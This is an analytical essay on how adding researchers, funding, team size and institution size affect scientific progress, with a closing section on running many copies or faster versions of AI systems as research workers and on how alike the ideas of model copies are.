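| 1,000 | 7.5 | 56.1 |

The two columns use different units, so only the growth within each column is meaningful. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts improves the best result by 44% with an exponential tail, but roughly triples it with a heavy tail. A large search is therefore much easier to justify in a field where a few results are worth far more than all the others.

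Citations have a very heavy tail, which suggests that the value of research may too. But scientists often cite papers because others have, so the most famous papers may not be as far ahead in value as they are in citations.

### Attempts that resemble one another

Researchers who trained in the same laboratories and use the same instruments may make the same mistakes. To represent this, suppose the quality of each attempt follows a normal distribution and any two attempts have a correlation of ρ:

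quality = √ρ × (part common to all attempts) + √(1 − ρ) × (part unique to this attempt)

More attempts raise the chance that one of them has a good unique part, but they don't improve the part they all share. The gain from searching is therefore multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between attempts. The best of 1,000 independent attempts is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.75, this halves to 1.6, about the same as the best of 12 independent attempts. Copies of one AI system could face the same limit if their ideas are very similar.

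Making attempts less similar can help more than making more of them. With 100 attempts and a correlation of 0.75, the expected best is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. Ten times as many attempts would raise it to 1.62, but reducing the correlation to 0.5 would raise it to 1.77 without adding any. This assumes that the unusual approaches are as good on average as the usual ones. If they are worse, reducing the correlation still raises the expected best as long as average quality falls by less than about half a standard deviation.

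### How scientists divide the work

Real scientists don't choose research directions at random. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that the pursuit of credit can lead them to work on rival methods, even when they all agree which method is most promising.

Suppose 100 chemists want to solve a problem, and ten people are enough to give any method its full chance of success. Method A has a 60% chance of working, and method B has an independent 30% chance. If all the chemists choose method A, they have a 60% chance of success. If at least ten work on each method, their chance rises to 72%, because there is a 28% chance that both methods fail.

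Chemists who want credit have a reason to switch from A to B. If everyone who uses a successful method shares the credit equally, each of 100 people on A can expect 0.6% of the credit for one success, whereas each of ten people on B can expect 3%. Chemists will keep switching until about 67 use A and 33 use B, when each can expect about 0.9%. Competing for credit gives the field a better chance of success than if all the chemists chose the method they thought more likely to work. Both methods are still crowded, though, since 20 chemists would have been enough. Another 100 chemists would add nothing unless some of them brought a third method.

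Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated a search with many more options. Their scientists move around a landscape where each location is a research approach and its height is the significance of the work it leads to. Some scientists ignore what others have done. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have already found valuable, and "mavericks" avoid approaches that others have tried. A community of followers did worse than one whose members ignored each other. Mavericks did better, and in mixed communities they led followers to produce more. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture would be ideal in many fields.

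Later work has weakened that conclusion. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, traced it to errors in the original analysis and argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) argued that the original model implies everyone should be a maverick, and blamed this on implausible assumptions. In her own version, dividing the labour between explorers and followers did help, though with a restriction. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language but found that small changes to the scientists' rules could matter a great deal. These models make it plausible that followers waste effort by crowding together, but a funder can't use them to work out how many mavericks to hire.

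### Why slower communication can help

Scientists who share everything may also give up on a good idea too soon. Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, modelled scientists who choose between a familiar method and a new one of uncertain value. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better, then revises that opinion using their own results and those of their contacts. If the new method is better but gives poor results early on by chance, a community where everyone hears every result may abandon it. Communities with fewer links settled on the better method more often but took longer to agree.

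The mistake can last because it stops people from collecting the evidence that would correct it. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) points out that, in a related model, a false consensus is always stable because nobody tests the better option. A true consensus can still break down after a long enough run of misleading results.

Suppose the pooled early results of ten laboratories have a 10% chance of making a good method look bad. If the laboratories form two groups that don't communicate, each group has less evidence, so its chance of wrongly rejecting the method might rise to 20%. But the chance that both groups abandon it is 4%, and if one group persists, it can later convince the other.

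*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) uses research on stomach ulcers to illustrate the problem. A large study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause, and most researchers dropped the idea for about three decades before new work showed it was right. Zollman's model suggests that scientists with strong initial opinions can also keep a field from abandoning an idea. But if scientists are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may never agree on the truth.

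Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that having fewer links helps only under some settings of the model, mainly when it is hard to tell which method is better. When experiments give clear answers, sharing the results quickly is better.

### Funding that tolerates failure

A funder can also get more exploration from the researchers it already funds. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people rather than projects. It usually appoints researchers for five years, is lenient at the first review, and gives those it drops two more years of funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funds a specified project for three to five years and is less forgiving of failure at renewal.

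In 1980, NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter specific genes in mammalian cells because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put most of his grant into it anyway and later shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting techniques.

One success can't show which system works better, so Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants. After they dropped people without a good match, 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners remained. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists and compared how the two groups' output changed over time.

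The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected, 55% more papers in the most-cited 5%, and almost twice as many in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work. Their topics were newer and overlapped less with their previous research. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that they took greater risks, because superior talent alone should have led to fewer failures.

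The two groups performed similarly for the first three years and diverged only after four or five. A funder that reviewed the scientists after three years would have found no benefit.

Selection could still explain part of the effect, since HHMI's judges may have spotted people who were about to take up bolder work. HHMI scientists had generous budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers, but extra money is a less convincing explanation for the change of topics. Azoulay and colleagues caution that only exceptionally promising scientists are eligible, so the programme might work less well if expanded.

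### Small teams and the disruption index

A funder might also get more exploration from small teams. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, tested this with more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The 2019 version in *Nature*, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, used more than 65 million. Both relied on the disruption index, which measures whether later work cites a paper instead of its predecessors or together with them:

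D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. The index runs from −1, for a paper that only develops earlier work, to 1, for a paper that completely replaces it.

As teams grew from one member to 50, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Single authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientist's work in teams of different sizes and accounted for the content of that work. But small teams with government grants were no more disruptive than large teams, possibly because reviewers prefer safe proposals, as Capecchi's did.

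The index, D, has a serious flaw because it depends partly on how many references a paper lists. Suppose 40 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both it and at least one of its references, and 40 cite only its references. D is then 0.2. If the paper had listed a few more references, ten of the first 40 might also have cited one of those, and D would fall to zero even though the discovery is the same. Larger teams tend to list more references, so their papers can look less disruptive for that reason alone.

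Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, reanalysed 7.8 million articles with controls for this problem. The effect of team size on the index was tiny, and it became positive for teams of eight or more. They also objected that Wu and colleagues mostly reported percentile ranks. Most papers have almost the same score, so a tiny change in score can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

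In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied that the critics had counted citations for only five years, which is too short because small teams' papers often become influential later. They reproduced the positive effect of team size with a five-year window, but it turned negative with windows of ten years or more, even after they controlled for the number of references.

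Newer results contradict that reply. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those in single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or 30. They also devised an index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Across 47 million papers, the index rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

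Huang and Xie tested the new index on 1,469 papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs, and it distinguished them from ordinary papers much better than the old index did. But this may be partly because papers with more citations tend to score higher on it. Suppose a reference has 200 citations from papers that don't cite the new work. A new paper with 1,000 citations, 100 of them shared with that reference, scores 0.67. A new paper with ten citations, one of them shared, scores only 0.04, although 90% of the papers citing each new paper don't cite the reference. Breakthroughs and papers by large teams both tend to have more citations. Long reference lists may also contain more minor references, which later authors rarely cite alongside the paper, and this would raise large teams' scores under both of Huang and Xie's methods.

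The dispute leaves little basis for choosing a team size to get more disruptive research. Wu and colleagues also found that small teams draw on older and less popular work, and this finding is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the disruption index. It suggests that small teams explore more, though it doesn't show that their ideas are better.

### Large fields and the same famous papers

Even if extra researchers explore new directions, their colleagues may not notice what they find. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to read rely on well-known work to decide what matters, and many new ideas appearing at once can keep one another from getting wide attention.

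One study of 90.6 million papers, published in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014, found that the ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was only 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but 0.74 in a field with 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share received by the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

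Part of the greater stability is probably statistical. In a small field, two leading papers might receive 10 and 12 citations in a year, and chance could easily reverse their order the next year. In a field 100 times as large, they might receive 1,000 and 1,200, and chance would almost never reverse their order. A list of 50 papers is also a much smaller share of a large field.

A field can progress while its list of most-cited papers stays stable. Chu and Evans note that the most-cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, yet the field has made obvious progress. The paper describes a way to measure protein, and biologists can cite it while studying something new. Fields also tend to mature as they grow. Chu and Evans found an effect of size beyond the effect of time, but they acknowledge that their data can't rule out other causes.

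They also found that a smaller share of papers was disruptive in large fields. The share in the top 5% for disruption was 8.8% in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 3.6% with 10,000 and 0.6% with 100,000. These figures rely on the disputed index. If they are right, the number of such papers still rises with field size, from 88 a year to 360 and then 600, but the last tenfold expansion adds only about two-thirds more.

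### When extra people widen the search

Adding researchers broadens the range of ideas explored most when there are many untried directions and the newcomers would choose different ones. Newcomers who use the same methods as everyone else on popular topics crowd those topics instead. A funder could therefore ask applicants which existing groups would make the same attempt if they had the money, and favour proposals that no other group would attempt.

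Crowding also happens when researchers have more ideas than they can test. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) modelled an innovator who tests candidates in order of their chance of success, highest first. Each additional test therefore tends to be less likely to succeed, even without duplication. They warn that better predictions from AI may bring little benefit without more capacity for testing. Adding researchers who propose drugs may likewise bring little benefit if they have to wait for the same equipment.

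More laboratories can test more candidates at the same time, but some of the tests will turn out to be unnecessary. If ten drugs each have an independent 20% chance of working, testing all ten gives an 89% chance of finding at least one that works. Testing them one by one and stopping at the first success gives the same chance with an average of 4.5 tests. Ten laboratories working in parallel would finish in one round but use more than twice as many tests. The faster result may be worth the extra tests in an epidemic, but probably not when tests are expensive and there is no hurry.

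Communication can lead researchers to explore more ideas or fewer, depending on what they share. James Evans, in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, advises funders to support "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". That should make the groups' ideas less alike, but groups that don't know one another's plans will duplicate more work. A public register of projects could reduce this duplication without encouraging everyone to abandon a method after its first bad result.

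Newcomers also need enough time to try something that may fail. Canada's new research chairs last eight years, which is long enough for gains like those at HHMI to appear. But their holders may still choose safe projects if reviewers expect steady results.

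## Is it better to enlarge existing institutions or to found new ones?

Canada's programme sends its new researchers to existing institutions, which already have laboratories, libraries and payroll departments. A new institution would have to set these up before it could do much research, but it could choose its own research topics. Whether founding one is worth the cost depends partly on how large the existing institutions are.

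### The best size for an institution

Suppose an institution with n researchers loses the equivalent of F of them to tasks that don't grow with its size, such as running the accounts and maintaining the buildings. The others do research, with diminishing returns:

output = (n − F)^a

The exponent a could be below 1 because plans get distorted between levels of management, for instance. Output per researcher is (n − F)^a / n. It is low in a very small institution, where the fixed overhead takes up most people's time, and it falls again in a very large one because of the diminishing returns. To find the size at which it peaks, take its logarithm, a ln(n − F) − ln n, and set the slope to zero:

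a/(n − F) = 1/n

This gives a × n = n − F, so the best size is

n* = F/(1 − a)

With invented values of F = 20 and a = 0.9, the best size is 200 researchers.

| How 1,000 researchers are divided | People left for research | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| One institution of 1,000 | 980 | 492 |
| Five institutions of 200 | 900 | 535 |
| Twenty institutions of 50 | 600 | 427 |

Now suppose a funder adds another 1,000 researchers. It can double the size of every institution or found the same number of new ones.

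| Starting point | Output after doubling every institution | Output after founding as many again |
|---|---|---|
| One institution of 1,000 | 927 | 984 |
| Five institutions of 200 | 1,049 | 1,071 |
| Twenty institutions of 50 | 1,032 | 854 |

For the five institutions that were already at the best size, founding new ones gives only 2% more output than enlarging them. The difference is small because enlarging leaves 1,900 people free for research, compared with 1,800 for founding, which almost makes up for the diminishing returns in the larger institutions. For the twenty small institutions, enlarging gives 21% more output than founding. If there is only one institution of 1,000, the funder should found new ones, preferably five of 200, which would raise total output to 1,028, rather than another of 1,000.

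Choosing between enlarging institutions and founding new ones matters little near the best size, because output per researcher changes slowly there. Compared with an institution of 200 researchers, one of 100 produces 4% less per researcher and one of 400 produces 2% less, but one of 50 produces 20% less.

The best size is very sensitive to *a*. It is 100 researchers if *a* is 0.8, 400 if *a* is 0.95 and 2,000 if *a* is 0.99. If *a* is 1, there is no best size, and a larger institution is always better. No study has measured *a* precisely enough to distinguish 0.95 from 0.99, so a government can't use the formula to decide how large its universities should be.

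Real institutions also don't clearly follow the curve. The model implies that institutions of 200 produce 25% more per researcher than institutions of 50, but Burghardt and colleagues found that papers per researcher hardly depended on size. Small institutions may avoid some of the overhead, for example by buying services from others. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Burghardt and colleagues counted researchers in one field at a time, and a university with 50 physicists may have 2,000 other researchers who share the same buildings and accountants.

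### What the model leaves out

In the model, new institutions work at full strength from the first day. Suppose instead that five new institutions of 200 produce nothing in their first year, while the enlarged institutions get their full gain immediately. Founding then produces 514 fewer units of output than enlarging in the first year and only 22 more in each later year, so it would take about 23 years to catch up. If the alternative is to enlarge a single institution of 1,000, the five new institutions would catch up in a little over four years.

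The model also adds up the institutions' output as if they never made the same discovery. If new institutions duplicated more work than enlarged ones, the small advantage of founding them could disappear. Extra duplication equal to about 4% of the new institutions' output would be enough. Researchers in an enlarged institution may find it easier to learn what their colleagues are doing, although they could still be unaware of work in other departments.

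Expensive instruments are usually a reason to enlarge an existing institution. An electron microscope that stands idle half the time can serve twice as many researchers at little extra cost, but a new institution in another city would have to buy its own. Once the microscope is in use day and night, adding researchers at either institution means buying another microscope.

Separate institutions have an advantage when people disagree about which ideas are worth trying. Suppose each institution has an independent 10% chance of supporting an unpopular idea. With five institutions, the chance that at least one supports it is 41%, and with ten it is 65%. The gain from adding institutions would be smaller if universities let group leaders choose their own topics, because a single university can then contain many independent judges. It would also be smaller if the new institutions hired people with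 the same training and applied to the same funders.

### Small groups in large universities

Most universities combine both approaches, with many small research groups under one large organisation. *Is the university model an organizational necessity?* (Brandt and Schubert, 2013) tested whether this arrangement is efficient in Germany, comparing it to a holding company, which owns many businesses but largely lets them run themselves. A group should stay small if coordination gets harder as it grows, but it may still gain from belonging to a large university, for example by sharing equipment.

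They used a 2007 survey of research groups, each usually led by one professor, and their main analysis covered 258 groups. The average group in the survey had the equivalent of about four full-time researchers, after subtracting time spent on other duties, and the average university had about 6,100 staff. Brandt and Schubert fitted the formula

group's output = (group size)^β × (university size)^γ × other factors

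where the other factors included the number of students per staff member and the university's publication rate. The table converts their estimates of β and γ into changes in a group's number of publications.

| Field | Group doubles in size | Same-sized group at a university twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | +46% | +31% |
| Biotechnology | +37% | +46% |
| Economics | +26% | +50% |
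| Astrophysics | +23% | −5% |

The astrophysics figures come from only 25 groups, and neither differs significantly from zero. In the other fields, groups twice as large published less than twice as much, but groups at larger universities published more. Brandt and Schubert conclude that concentrating money on a few research groups is probably a mistake, while concentrating it on a few universities may make sense if the groups stay small. That would mean enlarging universities by adding groups.

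The biotechnology estimate implies a surprisingly large effect of university size. A group at a university with 10,000 staff would publish 3.5 times as much as an equally large group at a university with 1,000. The studies of Italian universities and of worldwide publications found no comparable effect. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from 18% to 81% more publications for a group at a university twice as large.

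One explanation is that able professors prefer large universities. Brandt and Schubert had almost no data on individual researchers' ability, and they acknowledge that universities with a lot of research may attract productive people more easily. In that case, a government that enlarged a university would move good professors there from elsewhere, and the country as a whole would gain much less.

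The evidence that groups should stay small is also open to question. Output per person may fall only because one leader's papers are averaged over more people, as in British biology. Schubert (2013), in *Are there Scale Economies in Scientific Production?*, applied data envelopment analysis to a survey of German groups in three fields and instead found increasing returns over some ranges of size and at least constant returns elsewhere. The results therefore seem to depend a good deal on the statistical method.

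Brandt and Schubert's formula can't identify a best size for a university, because in it greater size either always helps or always hurts. They also tried a more flexible curve and found no downturn among universities with about 170 to 14,000 staff. German universities therefore show no obvious sign of being too large, at least for the groups inside them.

### What 60 studies found

The same uncertainty appears in a wider set of studies. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviewed 60 papers, including 21 that looked for effects of scale in universities or research institutes. Nine found increasing returns, three found decreasing returns, and nine had mixed results. In one of the mixed studies, 36 of 52 American universities had increasing returns and the other 16 had decreasing returns. Scale was particularly important for small research universities,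 as one would expect if they have a fixed overhead.

Many of the studies measured something other than research, which weakens the count of nine against three in favour of large institutions. All 13 studies that estimated how a university's costs depend on its output counted students as part of that output. A large university may save money by teaching 500 undergraduates in one lecture hall, but that doesn't make its laboratories more productive. Eight of the 13 also used research funding or spending to measure research, so a university that spent more to make the same discoveries would appear to have produced more.

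Changing how research is measured can even reverse the result. In one study the review describes, Adams and Griliches found decreasing returns when they counted papers but increasing returns when they counted citations. The 60 papers' methods differed too much for the reviewers to compare their quality, so the review gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones.

The review also covers economies of scope, the savings from doing different kinds of research in one place. They matter here because a new institution often specialises in one subject, while an established university covers many. Of 22 studies, ten found variety an advantage, five found it a disadvantage, and seven found both. A study of 259 European universities found that those with more faculties were more efficient, but another found that more specialised universities performed better on average. A specialised institute is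 therefore not obviously a bad idea, though it may miss some of the benefits of having other subjects nearby.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule, so the reviewers advise funders to decide case by case whether to concentrate research in a few centres or spread it out.

### Concentrating or dispersing money

A funder that chooses a university still has to decide how to divide the money among its researchers. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviews 92 publications on this question. It excludes studies of whole institutions and covers only whether individuals and groups should get a few large grants or many smaller ones.

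Supporters of concentrating funding argue that a group needs enough people and equipment to do ambitious work, and that stable funding lets it take risks. Fewer grants also mean less paperwork. Some add that a small number of scientists produce most of the important research, so funding should be just as unequal.

Supporters of dispersal reply that nobody can reliably identify those scientists in advance. They see each grant as an experiment, so more grants give more chances of a breakthrough. They also worry that leaders of very large groups spend nearly all their time on administration, and that young researchers can't compete with established ones for money.

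Most of the evidence favors spreading research funding more widely. Of 19 studies that compared grant size with scientific performance, 17 found no effect, a negative effect, or gains that levelled off or shrank as grants grew. The other two found that performance improved with grant size, but they didn't test whether the gains shrank for the largest grants.

One study compared 458 grants from the normal budget of the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute with 165 that the institute funded through an economic stimulus programme. The median grant was $1.87 million in the normal group and $1.03 million in the stimulus group, but the two groups had a similar citation impact per million dollars. Another study compared holders of government research chairs in South Africa with similar researchers who had none, and found that each additional publication cost 22 times as much among the chair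 holders.

The South African result is a reason for caution about Canada's programme, which will spend most of its money on research chairs. But the study covered only 2009 to 2012, and the gains from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's long-term support took four or five years to appear. Chairs also fund work that isn't measured by publication counts, such as training students.

Even with diminishing returns, dividing money into smaller grants can reduce output. Suppose a laboratory needs $100,000 a year to stay open and produces one paper for each further $50,000. With $1 million a year, a funder could support ten laboratories that produce no papers, five that produce two each, or two that produce eight each. Splitting the money increases output only once a laboratory has covered its fixed costs and its returns have started to fall. Aagaard and colleagues likewise conclude that grants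 can be too small as well as too large.

Reported estimates of the point at which returns fall range from about $750,000 in Berg's study to about $4.5 million in a study of another American institute. Most of this difference may arise because the first figure is a laboratory's funding for one year, while the second is the total for one grant. Spread over five years, $4.5 million is $900,000 a year.

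Funding can also become concentrated without anyone intending it. *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* (Madsen and Aagaard, 2020) found that a small elite of researchers and a few topics received a large share of the money. Madsen and Aagaard suggest that public and private funders have overlapping priorities and don't coordinate their decisions. If ten funders each choose the most impressive applicant, they may all choose the same person. Founding new institutions won't spread research more widely if those institutions depend on the same funders.

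None of this contradicts the case for large universities, because an institution's size doesn't determine how evenly money is divided among its groups. A government can put 100 groups in one university and give each a modest grant, or put ten groups in a small institute and give nearly all the money to one of them.

### Large shared projects

Some research can't begin below a certain scale. If a particle accelerator costs 60% of a field's budget and the budget is divided equally between two laboratories, neither can afford one. The studies of grant size provide little evidence about such projects, because they mostly compare ordinary grants, whose recipients could do useful work with less money.

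European particle physicists solved this problem by sharing a laboratory, CERN, near Geneva. Its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, occupies a 27-kilometre tunnel. CERN has about 2,500 staff, but more than 10,000 visiting scientists use its equipment while continuing to work for universities and institutes elsewhere.

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider also preserved some independence. Two separate collaborations of about 3,000 scientists each, ATLAS and CMS, built their own detectors there. In 2012, each announced that it had found a new particle, the Higgs boson, in its own data. A single detector would have been cheaper, but physicists would have had less reason to trust the discovery.

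The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was large for a different reason. A small laboratory could sequence a short piece of DNA, but a complete human genome was far more useful than scattered pieces. Twenty centres in six countries shared most of the work, and each could sequence its pieces without waiting for the others, as long as all followed common standards. The participants also agreed on what a finished genome would look like, so the project didn't depend on choosing the right theory.

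A large project is riskier when scientists don't know what they are looking for. A single coordinated programme on stomach ulcers in the 1970s, for example, would probably have excluded bacteria, whereas one of many independent groups might have studied them.

Medium-sized projects may combine the disadvantages of small and large ones. The health research review describes a survey of European research projects in which participants rated how well projects had met their goals. Ratings were lowest for projects with budgets of about €1.8 million, and higher for smaller and larger projects. The benefits of building a network peaked at around 25 partners. The survey doesn't show that changing a project's budget would improve its results, since ambitious goals are harder to meet and may also attract more money.

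### When to enlarge and when to found

Enlarging an institution is usually safer than founding a new one when it is small, has spare equipment or already helps its researchers do better work. Enlarging is also better when results are urgent. During an epidemic, for example, a health ministry would do better to hire virologists for laboratories that already have safety permits than to spend three years building a new laboratory.

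A new institution makes more sense when existing ones are very large or have all rejected a promising line of research. It can also help a region with few researchers, where the nearest university is too far for them to use its equipment. The founders need to plan for enough staff to justify the fixed overhead, because a new institution that stays at a quarter of its best size may never be efficient.

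A funder that can't decide could start a new institute inside an existing university. The institute could use the university's accountants and laboratories while it is small, but have its own director, budget and hiring committee. If it grows large enough to support its own administration, it could separate. The risk is that the university gradually takes control of its hiring, and the institute ends up making the same choices as everyone else.

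## What changes when the added workers are AI systems?

A funder that enlarges an institution or founds a new one has to find people to work there. If it adds AI systems instead, it can run more copies of the same system, so its supply of workers depends on computers rather than applicants. The models of human research still apply, but several of their parameters change.

| Parameter | Added people | Added copies of an AI model |
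|---|---|---|
| Ability of the next worker | Tends to fall as hiring continues | Same as the last copy |
| Time before the worker is useful | Years of training | Almost none, once the model exists |
| Working speed | Roughly fixed | Depends on hardware and software |
| Coordination cost | Grows with size | Possibly lower, because copies can share files |
| Similarity of ideas (ρ) | Varies with training and background | Probably high |
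| Leader's time | Scarce | Still scarce if a person leads |

### Copying instead of hiring

Copying a model avoids talent dilution because every copy is equally able. In the earlier example of a field that grows tenfold, progress speeds up only 5.6-fold, mainly because the recruits are less able than the existing researchers. If they were equally able, the field would progress about nine times as fast as before, with the same amount of duplicated work.

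This gain depends on how good the model is. If a model works at the level of a new doctoral student, it can do the work of many such students but not that of a professor, however many copies are run. Uniform ability is also a disadvantage in fields where only the best result counts. A university that hires 100 people may by luck get one who is far better than the rest, but no copy of a model will be far better than the other 99.

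Copies also need almost no training time, so the number of AI workers could grow much faster than the number of human researchers, as long as there are enough computers. But each copy uses hardware that, in AI research, could run experiments instead.

### Coordination and the best size of an institution

When a person leaves a research group, much of what they know goes with them. An AI agent can pass on its complete notes, and a second agent can start from the same text. Copies of an agent may therefore lose less information than people do when they divide up work or pass instructions down a hierarchy.

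Even a modest increase in the exponent a would greatly increase the best size of an institution. In the earlier example, with a fixed overhead of 20 workers, raising a from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the best size from 200 workers to 2,000. The overhead may change too. AI workers need no offices or payroll, but someone has to maintain their computers and keep them secure. If the overhead fell to 10 workers and a were 0.99, the best size would be 1,000.

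These values of a are invented. Sharing everything may also be unwise, because agents that read the same files are more likely to choose the same direction, much like scientists who hear every result at once and abandon a good method too early. Experiments on agent teams give a better idea of how much coordination hurts their performance in practice.

### Copies tend to have the same ideas

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found an early sign that copies of an AI system produce similar ideas. They had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas, and only about 5% of them, or 200, were not duplicates. Drawing 4,000 times at random from 200 equally likely ideas would give the same result. If the model worked this way, the first 1,000 attempts would have found about 199 of the ideas, and the other 3,000 would have added only about one more.

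Blind reviewers in that study rated the model's individual ideas as more novel than those of human experts, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate science. But when researchers in a follow-up study carried out both the model's and the experts' ideas, those that had seemed highly novel did not live up to their ratings.

Newer systems seem to have the same problem. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas with five agent systems and five language models. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same research area, and they stayed closer to the agents' starting literature than later human work did.

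Using several different models increases the variety of ideas only modestly. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gave models from four companies the text of papers and asked for new hypotheses extending the work. For one set of papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, while ten from ten different models amounted to 3.6.

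Such numbers depend on how researchers measure similarity. Many studies turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the lists. Embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning. In an example from *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026), two AI-generated products, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71 for similarity because both descriptions mentioned sensors and an app, while two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37.

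Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found a related weakness in a well-known study that had treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign that models were converging. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas also passed this threshold, because they answered the same question. There was still some convergence, since pairs of answers in the original study passed the threshold two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, about 80% of the answers compared time to a river.

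Deng and colleagues asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same instructions in 99 separate sessions. They classified every idea by its setting, the need it met and the form of the product, rather than using embeddings. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these categories, and the model's covered 89.

The difference came mostly from where each session started. Within a session, the model moved into new categories as quickly as a person did. But the first ideas from ten people covered about 14 categories, compared with nine for ten GPT-4o sessions and only four for ten sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model. Better models may therefore start in more similar directions.

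Simple instructions made the ideas much more diverse. When each GPT-4o session took on the role of a different, randomly chosen person, such as a retired politician or an ink chemist, the sessions covered 208 combinations, as many as the human participants did. Diversity exceeded the human level when the model also had to draft short titles and make them more different before writing out its ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably raised diversity.

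It isn't clear how well asking models to adopt different personas would work for research. Pretending to be an ink chemist may lead a model to suggest a different consumer product, but it doesn't give the model the unpublished results and failed experiments that a real chemist remembers. Diversity also helps only if the unusual ideas are good enough to pursue.

Duplication matters less when attempts are cheap. If only 5% of ideas are distinct, each distinct idea costs 20 times as much as an attempt. A laboratory can accept this if an attempt costs a few cents and a program removes the duplicates before anyone tests them, but not if each attempt is a six-month experiment.

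### More workers or faster workers

AI systems can also work faster than people, and working faster has a different effect from adding workers. Greenblatt and Lifland separated the two effects in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), a thought experiment about three AI companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
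| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

NormalCorp resembles a future AI company, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI systems have taken over its research. AutomatedCorp's 200,000 AI copies work 50 times as fast as people, so each does 50 years of work in one calendar year. To workers that fast, the company's chips seem 50 times slower, which the table represents as fewer chips used for a longer time.

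Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. They argue that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar step, so anyone who shares the first guess should expect full automation to speed up progress at least tenfold. Their best guess is a speedup of about 20-fold.

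The steps differ in the number of workers, which rises fivefold in the first and 50-fold in the second. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these increases to allow for worse crowding in a larger workforce. With an exponent of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, the extra workers multiply effective labour by a little over three in each step.

Speed avoids this penalty. If N workers each run at speed v, and everything they use also speeds up, a field's pace is proportional to

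v × N^λ

Making workers think 50 times faster does not give them more colleagues to consult or more colleagues' work to duplicate. Faster workers also help when each step of a project depends on the last, whereas extra workers would have to wait for the earlier steps to finish.

| Change | Pace if λ = 0.4 | Pace if λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times as many workers | 4.8 times | 19 times |
| Workers 50 times as fast | 50 times | 50 times |
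| Both | 239 times | 940 times |
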